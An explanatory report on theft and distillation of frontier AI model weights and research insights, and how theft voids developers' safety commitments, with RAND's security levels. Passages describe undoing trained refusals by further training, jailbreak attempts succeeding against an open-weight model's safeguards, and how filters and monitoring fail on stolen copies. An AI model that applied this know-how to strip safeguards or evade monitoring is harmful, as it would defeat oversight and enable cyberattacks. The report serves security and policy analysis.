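# Theft of AI models and research secrets, and the limits it sets on developers' voluntary restraint

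## What can be stolen and what voluntary restraint covers

Model theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of the knowledge needed to build one. For frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable available, theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because many of them have promised to limit what they build or release. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish protocols for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea. A safety policy names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will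 then apply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

### How training produces a file of weights

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software feeds examples through the network, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned about language, facts, programming and much else. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training by rewarding some outputs and penalising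 others, which can teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

Training an AI model uses computing power, data and technique to produce a file of numbers. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, put the file's size for today's leading models at several terabytes in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

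Making the file costs far more than using it. Bengio and colleagues put the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated the computing cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or about 750 words. At those prices, the training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. The prices are out of date, but the imbalance comes from the method, because training has to find the right numbers by working through an enormous set of examples, while running the model only applies them.

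Someone who has the weights needs little else to run the model. RAND listed two requirements: enough computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

### Weights, insights and copied answers

Outsiders can gain from a developer's work without obtaining the weights, but what they gain is different. Toner told the senators that a thief who has the weights gets the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the money to train it, and can then modify the model or build on it.

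Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among them network designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for refining a trained model and tricks for running one faster. Between 2012 and 2023, better technique alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some fit into a sentence or two. Many move openly between companies when researchers change jobs.

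Unlike a stolen model, a stolen research insight cannot be run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model by using people's judgements of its answers, before its inventors published it. That adversary would have gained no new model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. It would still have needed chips, data and capable engineers. Insights are therefore worth most to organisations already close to the frontier, although a thief without those resources could sell an insight to an organisation that has them.

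Distillation is a way of copying some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers to a large number of questions or tasks and training a weaker model on them. Developers routinely distill their own models. Google's smaller Gemini Flash models, for example, are distilled versions of its larger ones. The dispute is over rivals doing it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Toner, distillation can speed up or replace parts of training, chiefly the creation of training data, but it cannot copy a whole model, and the public evidence does not establish how much it has contributed to Chinese progress.

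Her testimony also covered training datasets and chip designs. Both are valuable, and thieves have taken material of both kinds, but neither provides a working model. Chip designs are also of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

### Theft, leaks, open release and independent discovery

People outside a developer can obtain its models or techniques in several ways, only some of which are theft. Theft means taking, without permission, something the developer meant to keep. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology.

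In this report, a leak starts with a person or organisation that the developer trusted with a copy. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model with approved researchers in early 2023, and a copy soon appeared online for anyone to download. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. Bengio and colleagues reported that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. These findings can both be true because a leak is distinct from a theft.

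A developer can choose to publish a model's weights, which makes the model "open-weight". OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and anyone can now run or alter them. In practice, the decision cannot be undone. Hosting sites can take the files down, which will stop many casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already saved.

Independent discovery involves no transfer, because another group works out the same thing for itself. Clear examples are hard to find. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's results at least partly to algorithmic innovation, and Toner warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances rest on theft alone. But DeepSeek is one of the three companies that Anthropic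 accused of unauthorised distillation. Original work and copying can go into the same model, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much each contributed.

A developer can guard against theft with better security, and against leaks mainly by taking care over who receives the model file. Neither measure will stop a competitor from publishing an equally capable model or having the same idea eighteen months later.

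### Forms of voluntary restraint

Voluntary restraint here means any limit on building, releasing or selling AI that a developer sets for itself without a law requiring it. Some forms of restraint leave more to steal than others.

- A developer can decline to train a model. No weights then exist, so there are none to steal, and this is the only form of restraint of which that is true. The know-how for building the model may still exist in the company's documents and in its researchers' heads, and a well-equipped rival could use it.
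- It can train a model and not release it. Outsiders then cannot question the model, which closes off distillation through a public service. The weights are still on the company's computers, and they may be in daily use there, since frontier companies increasingly rely on their own models, including some unreleased ones, for internal work. Once a copy is in other hands, the decision to withhold the model no longer keeps it out of use.
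- It can release the model to selected users only. This works for as long as the developer decides who gets in. The holder of a copy makes its own list. Much depends on what the selected users receive: access through a website or programming interface gives them answers, while a download gives them the weights, as with LLaMA.
- It can release the model behind safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring for misuse. Most of this protection disappears with a stolen copy, for reasons set out below.
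- It can pause, stopping development or further releases for a time. A pause does nothing to weights that already exist, and a thief who has them can continue the work while the original developer waits.

Safeguards allow a developer to sell a capable model while claiming to contain its dangers. Some of them run on the developer's systems, separately from the model. Filters screen what users type and what the model returns, monitoring systems look for patterns of misuse, and staff close offending accounts. A copy of the weights includes none of this. Trained refusals are part of the weights and are copied with them, but Bengio and colleagues report that people with access to a model's weights can undo its safety training by training it a little further, and can adapt it for harmful uses. METR says that safeguards on a released model are effective only while the developer keeps secure possession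 of the weights, and Magic, a developer of coding models, concedes the same in its own policy.

Distillation also weakens safeguards. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to retain the protections of the original. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, since it competes with the firms it accuses, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Whoever trains the new model chooses which answers to collect and which refusals to teach, and the new model runs without the original developer's filters.

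A developer's safety policy, list of approved users or decision to delay release governs a model only while the developer controls every copy. Someone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities without agreeing to any of these conditions. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push established companies towards caution. A developer could therefore keep all its commitments and still fail to stop a dangerous ability from spreading. Holding a model back may even make it a more attractive target, because stealing it would provide something nobody can buy.

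### Who might take a model, and why

States have the most resources and the broadest aims. A government might want a frontier model for intelligence work, military planning or offensive hacking, or to help its own industry catch up. RAND grades attackers on a five-step scale that ends with the best-resourced state operations, and matches each step with a level of security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed reviews that placed both companies' security at or just below the third level of a five-level scale.

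Rival firms want to save time and money. According to an April 2026 White House memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The match may be only apparent, since a distilled model may do well on the tasks its makers copied and less well on others.

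The line between states and firms is not always clear. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of aggressive distillation, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. This is a weaker charge than directing the distillation, but it suggests that what a company takes for commercial reasons may also become available to its government.

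Criminal groups are more likely to want money or a tool for committing crimes. They could demand payment from the developer, sell what they took, or remove the model's refusals and use it to help with fraud and hacking. Few of them could make much use of a training method, but more could use a finished model if they could find the computers to run it.

Insiders are people, such as employees and contractors, who misuse their legitimate access for their own benefit or someone else's. Linwei Ding, a Google employee, took large volumes of confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the company's AI chips. In January 2026 Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the American Economic Espionage Act. The security experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Insiders may also be bribed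 or threatened into working for any of the other takers.

Whether a theft is discovered depends partly on what the thief wants the model for. If a company sells a service built on a stolen model, the original developer can examine that service for evidence, but an intelligence agency can use its copy in private for years. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights by the end of 2025 is therefore weaker evidence against theft by states than against theft by anyone else.

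## What a stolen model gives its new holder

A stolen frontier model is a file of several terabytes, and to run it the new holder needs accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning roughly three trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte per weight, such a model takes up about three terabytes, which is more than any single accelerator holds in its memory, so the holder needs more than one.

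Serving software divides the model among many chips and shares their time between many requests. Free programs do this for open-weight models, but a closed model may have an unusual layout that they do not support, so the holder also needs engineers who can adapt the software. An AI company or a large state already has such engineers. A criminal group would have to find them, and would probably also have to rent chips from a company that might ask how they would be used.

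### Computing power and the number of agents

The number of chips limits how much work a holder can get out of the model at once. As an invented example, suppose one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and an agent, meaning one continuous session in which the model works through a task, uses 50.

- A thief with 10,000 chips can produce 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million tokens a second. Dividing by 50 gives 200,000 agents running at the same time.
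- An owner with 100 times as many chips, or 1 million, can produce 1 billion tokens a second and run 20 million agents.

Each of the thief's agents is as able as each of the owner's, but the owner has 100 times as many.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, applied the same multiplication to the chips that manufacturers should be able to produce from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, they could run about 1.9 billion. Because agents work nights and weekends, that many would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. At that rate, the thief's 200,000 agents would work as many hours as about 840,000 full-time employees. The comparison covers only hours, and the quality of agents' work varies.

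The age of the chips matters too. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A thief with older chips than the owner's would therefore be further behind than a simple count of chips would suggest.

A hundredfold gap in computing power is realistic between a frontier developer and a small company, but the gap between the leading states is smaller. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Smuggling may narrow the gap a little. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. A developer also has to divide its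 chips between serving paying customers and training new models, whereas a government could use all its chips for a few tasks. The same 200,000 agents might be too few for a business with millions of customers but more than anyone could supervise in a hacking campaign.

Some demanding tasks cost little to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company network in which one long attempt used 100 million tokens and cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. A thief would instead pay for chips, electricity and staff, and might spend more per token than the developer does because the thief lacks the developer's economies of scale.

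### Safeguards inside and outside the file

The classifiers that block dangerous requests, the monitoring and the account bans that protect a hosted model all depend on controlling access to it, as AISI points out, so none of them works on a stolen copy. A thief also avoids checks on who may open an account. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of breaking into software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

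A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for every user at once, as Bengio and colleagues note, but it cannot make the holder of a copy install the fix. Legal terms won't stop someone prepared to ignore them either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

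GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is a useful test because Z.ai tried to protect it, saying it had added request screening, monitoring and trained refusals. Baptista and Chen report that critics say such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download a model and alter it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for Anthropic in which simple attempts to get round the safeguards succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attempts failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but even if its comparison is fair, the Claude models were tested with their safeguards in place. A stolen Claude would have only the safeguards that training had built into its weights.

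A stolen copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but the new holder can undo them with further training. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and add that users can weaken a model's safety training even by accident. When AISI tested recent open-weight models, their safeguards were barely an obstacle.

A developer can get more lasting protection against misuse of a stolen copy by leaving a dangerous ability out of the model altogether. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also damage useful abilities. OpenAI used some methods of this kind in its gpt-oss models, and reported that versions deliberately retrained for harm still fell short of its threshold for high capability. Moonshot similarly measured and then reduced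 Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) before publishing the weights, according to Maier.

Developers of closed models have less reason than open-weight developers to remove dangerous abilities from a model, because they rely on safeguards outside it and want to sell the same abilities to people defending computer systems. A stolen closed model may therefore have abilities that a careful open-weight developer would have removed.

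### Uses of a stolen copy

The simplest use of a stolen model is to ask it for help that the developer would have refused. Some of the best public evidence is on hacking, because researchers can test it with open-weight models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six versions of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at about $1,000 per version. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use of such models could transform cybercrime by letting each criminal manage a team of hacking agents without a provider watching.

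An intelligence service would value the same privacy. In 2025 Anthropic exposed what it called the first large-scale espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. It could do so because the operators were using its hosted model. Had they used a stolen copy, their targets and methods would have stayed on their own computers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government and so has a commercial interest in the threat, but its account is consistent with Anthropic's. There is much less evidence about other military uses.

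Faster AI research could be worth more than either. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. This does not prove that research is moving faster, but it suggests that OpenAI expects some benefit. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that speeds up AI research fivefold and is used only inside the company. A country that was behind could steal it to speed up its own research. A thief short of chips would probably gain less than fivefold, because the agents and the experiments they designed would compete for the same hardware. Banerjee expects the weights to reveal little about how the developer made the model, apart from its architecture, unless the developer had trained it on internal documents.

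A holder can also study the copy for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious users may be able to find flaws in closed models by examining similar open-weight ones, without a provider monitoring them. A stolen copy would be even more useful, since it is identical to the model the developer is running. Any flaw the thief found would also be in the hosted version until the developer noticed and corrected it.

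Reselling a stolen model looks less promising. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not make money from a public service built on one, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. Current prices support this argument, since customers can already legally buy cheaper alternatives to the most expensive American models. Moonshot, for example, charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A thief could instead sell the copy privately to another government. Banerjee suggests that some governments might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that stolen weights would be worth that much.

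### How quickly the value falls

Stolen weights lose value as the developer builds newer models and other companies catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public, the model matched the overall score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By that measure, a copy of Fable 5.1 stolen on its release day would have kept its advantage over open-weight models for about nine weeks.

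Newer models are often cheaper to run as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, which came out four months later. The gap was larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. These are advertised prices, so they include whatever profit each company makes, but the trend extends well beyond these two pairs of models. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best frontier models within a year.

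A stolen copy loses value compared with the alternatives as they improve, but it can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. A company that wants to sell the best model on the market needs a new one every few months, while a group planning a single attack can use an old model for as long as it needs. The developer's later progress does not make the copy any less dangerous, although better defences might.

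### The argument from open-weight models

If a free model is nearly as good as the best closed one, a thief gains little by stealing the closed one. Banerjee gives this as a reason to doubt the resale value of stolen weights, in a blog post described at the outset as hastily written. In June 2026, Risky Business made a similar argument in the title of *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced that April and offered only to selected defenders. If anyone will soon be able to download a model with the same ability, guarding or withholding one would seem to achieve little.

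How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that index, scored 160, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the two best closed models. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

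Open-weight models can lag less on cybersecurity than they do overall. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the June 2026 model about equal to a closed model from December 2025 overall, but equal to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. A more serious problem is that public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months where the test material was public, but eight to ten months where it was private. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, deliberately or not. A lag of three months is therefore probably near the bottom of the plausible range.

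For models already on general sale, the sceptics have a good case even if the true gap is twice as long. A thief would gain a few months over a free download, but only through a difficult operation that might prompt every developer to tighten its security. Some thieves would still think that worthwhile, but they could add only limited harm, because others could already do much the same with free models.

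The argument is much weaker for unreleased models, and Banerjee makes an exception for them. Raschka measures the lag between closed and open-weight models from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, and acknowledges that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a company keeps a model to itself for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that. Someone who stole it at the start would have a nine-month advantage over everyone relying on open-weight models. Voluntary restraint also matters most for unreleased models, since a developer that has already sold a model to the public has little left to withhold.

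Mythos Preview is the best real example. Fasano and colleagues report that open-weight models with similar hacking ability arrived about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In the meantime, the selected defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders some time, even though it could not keep the ability scarce for long. A thief with a copy in April could have spent those five months searching the same software for flaws to exploit before the defenders repaired them.

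Months matter in cybersecurity because repairs take time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Even that may be too short. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to cyberattacks, and expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. The Firefox experiment needed only the time between when a fix was published and when it reached users' computers. Theft would remove some or all of the defenders' preparation time, and they might not know it.

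The sceptical argument also assumes that open-weight developers will keep publishing models with dangerous abilities intact. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, and Moonshot went further by reducing its model's skill at writing exploits. That reduction seems to have had a modest effect so far. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open-weight model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. If later efforts work better, open-weight models could fall further behind in the abilities that closed developers most want to control, and a free download would become a poorer substitute for a stolen model.

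## Theft of training methods and research findings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some algorithmic insights strategically more valuable than any single model, because a stolen training method can improve every later model. How long an insight stays valuable depends on how soon a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it, which may take weeks or years.

They also found no strong link between an insight's value and the difficulty of stealing it. In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they trained them on. With the same computing power, a smaller model trained on more data would perform better. DeepMind published the result, but one overheard remark could have given it away if the company had wanted to keep it secret. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of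 code is much harder to steal.

### Effective compute

Researchers measure the value of better methods by how much extra computing power they replace. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new technique lets a developer reach the same performance with a third of the training computation, efficiency triples, and so does the effective compute of the developer's existing chips.

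Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and a rival has 20. Both start with an efficiency of 1, so the rival has 20% of the leader's effective compute. The leader's researchers spend a year finding techniques that triple efficiency, and the rival steals the techniques before the leader has trained anything with them. The rival now has 20 × 3 = 60 units of effective compute, or 60% of the leader's 100.

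That result holds only if the leader stands still and the rival had none of the gains already. The other possibilities look quite different:

| Who uses the new techniques | Leader's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Only the leader | 300 | 20 | 7% |
| Only the rival | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both | 300 | 60 | 20% |

Theft can cancel a leader's advantage in methods, but not its advantage in chips. Leaders also usually keep advancing. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency has grown threefold, so effective compute has grown about fifteenfold a year.

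A leader that paused training while its researchers kept working would be the exception, because a rival that stole two years of their results would have 20 × 9 = 180 units, compared with the leader's 100.

The size of a year's gains is uncertain. The threefold figure roughly matches the eight-month halving described earlier, compounded over a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also estimated about threefold by tracking the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Those prices reflect the cost of running models, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

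Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At tenfold, the rival in the example would reach 200 units after stealing one year's gains. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. The estimates vary widely partly because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and partly because most tests become too easy too quickly to compare models over many years.

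A thief might gain less than any of these figures suggest. Epoch AI attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, and a description of a method does not include the data. Some techniques also work better at larger scale. One set of experiments compared an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Switching to the transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computation. A rival with a fifth of the leader's chips might therefore get less than a threefold gain from techniques that triple the leader's efficiency. The experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so the effect at the frontier could differ.

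### RAND's survey of the threats

RAND published its study of algorithmic insights in July 2026 as a companion to its earlier report on weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, meaning individual techniques that an attacker might combine, and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining access controls
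- bypassing access controls altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- human intelligence, meaning spying through people
- unexpected access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers

Thirty-eight of the vectors also appear in the report on weights. The other six are new, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or learn it by seeing it on a screen, which they can't do with several terabytes of weights.

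The assessment draws on 20 specialists. Half attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the rest contributed in writing. They considered human intelligence the most serious threat, and thought even amateurs could manage several of the techniques, because these depend more on careless staff or badly configured systems than on the attacker's skill. These findings are expert judgements rather than counts of real thefts. Most of the group worked in security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group probably knew more about how secrets leak than about the effects of strict precautions on research.

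### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five insight security levels (ISLs), one for each of its five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and the matching protections for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Test models kept off the public internet; software that detects intruders |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted devices; research shared only with teams that need it; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
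| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices or removable drives |
| ISL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; the most sensitive work on networks with no internet connection; two-person access to the most sensitive material; shielded and soundproofed rooms |
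| ISL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Staff confined to one compartment; security clearances; separate suppliers; work only at approved secure sites |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and RAND thinks many frontier developers may already follow it. ISL3 is closer to what a defence contractor does. The researchers say only that someone could plausibly claim an ISL5 system would stop most top-priority state operations.

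A company can choose different security levels for different assets. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its research insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. The insights would then be open to the same states the company was trying to keep away from its weights.

### Compartmentalisation

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need research insights to do their jobs. It can still limit how much each person and each computer holds, so that a thief who gets in finds only part of the company's knowledge. RAND treats this practice, called compartmentalisation, as the organising principle of insight security.

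Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. A researcher on the data team wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

- Without any precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher saves a copy on a laptop.
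- At ISL1 the company's systems are better protected, but any employee can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs only one employee's account.
- At ISL2 the request goes through managers, and the researcher gets a summary. The separation depends on staff following the custom.
- At ISL3 someone on the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software flags it as the first transfer between the two compartments.
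- At ISL4 two people must approve the transfer. The researcher's copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked.
- At ISL5 the researcher does not know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on the request, two people on the training team write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and the company delivers it on a physical drive under a two-person rule.

From ISL2 upwards, the researcher gets much the same answer, but providing it takes more time and more people at each higher level. By ISL4, an attacker who controlled all of the data team's computers would learn nothing about the recipe beyond the summary.

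AI tools can undo this separation. An internal coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show programmers material from compartments they cannot access. The company therefore has to restrict the assistant's access as well as its staff's.

### What the highest levels cost

At ISL4, security begins to affect employees' private lives. They need approval before travelling abroad, must report relationships that could be used to pressure them, and can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They must leave personal phones outside secure areas, and guards may search their bags when they leave. A security team looks for warning signs in building records, travel and communications.

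At ISL5 the company bans all remote work on protected insights and restricts travel further. Its buildings must meet US government standards for handling the most sensitive intelligence, and staff may have to live on site or next door. Only people cleared under a single country's system could see certain insights, so a company with international staff might have to exclude some of the researchers who developed them. Building the facilities and vetting the staff could take years, and RAND doubts that companies could do all this without government help.

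The rules also slow research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. For example, a developer that would otherwise triple its efficiency every year would only about double it if it lost four months of progress a year to security. That slowdown might let a rival catch up even if the rival could not steal the developer's methods.

Among the specialists RAND consulted, some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for shielded rooms and similar measures, while most from intelligence work thought them essential for defending against states. Neither side disputed that the highest levels of security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the cost.

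### Limits of protection

Researchers take part of a company's knowledge with them when they change employers, and they may not realise which parts are secret. Courts can punish someone who copies files before leaving, but policing what people remember is much harder. The specialists also worried about employees revealing secrets in conference talks and casual conversation, since AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly. At ISL5 a company forbids any discussion of protected insights outside its secure areas, but it cannot monitor every private conversation.

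Products also reveal some ideas. When OpenAI released a model that worked through problems at length before answering, its competitors learned that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek appeared to catch up within months. Other techniques, such as a small change to the training process, are not visible in the product and may stay secret for longer.

Secrecy can delay the spread of an insight without preventing it. A developer deciding how much disruption to accept for the sake of secrecy has to guess how long the delay will last, and it cannot know how close others are to the same idea.

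### Limits of theft

A thief with enough chips and engineers would still lack the experience of the people who wrote the stolen document. Researchers learn which problems to expect in a long training run and which promising ideas have already failed, and they write down only some of this. Weapons programmes have also struggled when they lacked unwritten skills. To get this experience, a rival may have to hire the people who have it.

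DeepSeek's spending gives some idea of how much work goes into developing a training method. The company reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief could avoid many of the failed experiments but would still need chips for the final run and engineers to adapt the method to different hardware and data.

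Post-training methods are easier to use because they improve an existing model. A small team could apply one to a free open-weight model without paying for pre-training. RAND suggests that these methods may therefore deserve particular attention, along with techniques for getting more out of a model while it is running. If stolen knowledge ever helps a group with few chips do serious harm, it will probably be of this kind.

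### Discoveries that companies keep secret

Developers now also hold dangerous findings unrelated to building AI. On December 2, 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use today, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* for the news site The Record. Cryptography is the mathematics that secures messages, payments and software updates. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers.

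British officials confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and would not name the algorithms affected. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

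These findings fall outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight because they do not help anyone build better AI. They could be just as hard to protect, since a mathematical result may fit in a short document. A thief could also benefit from them without training a model. A government is the most likely buyer or thief. Britain's cybersecurity agency does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, while the National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. New encryption will protect future messages, but not those already recorded. Because so little has been published, outsiders cannot tell how much a thief could do with the findings.

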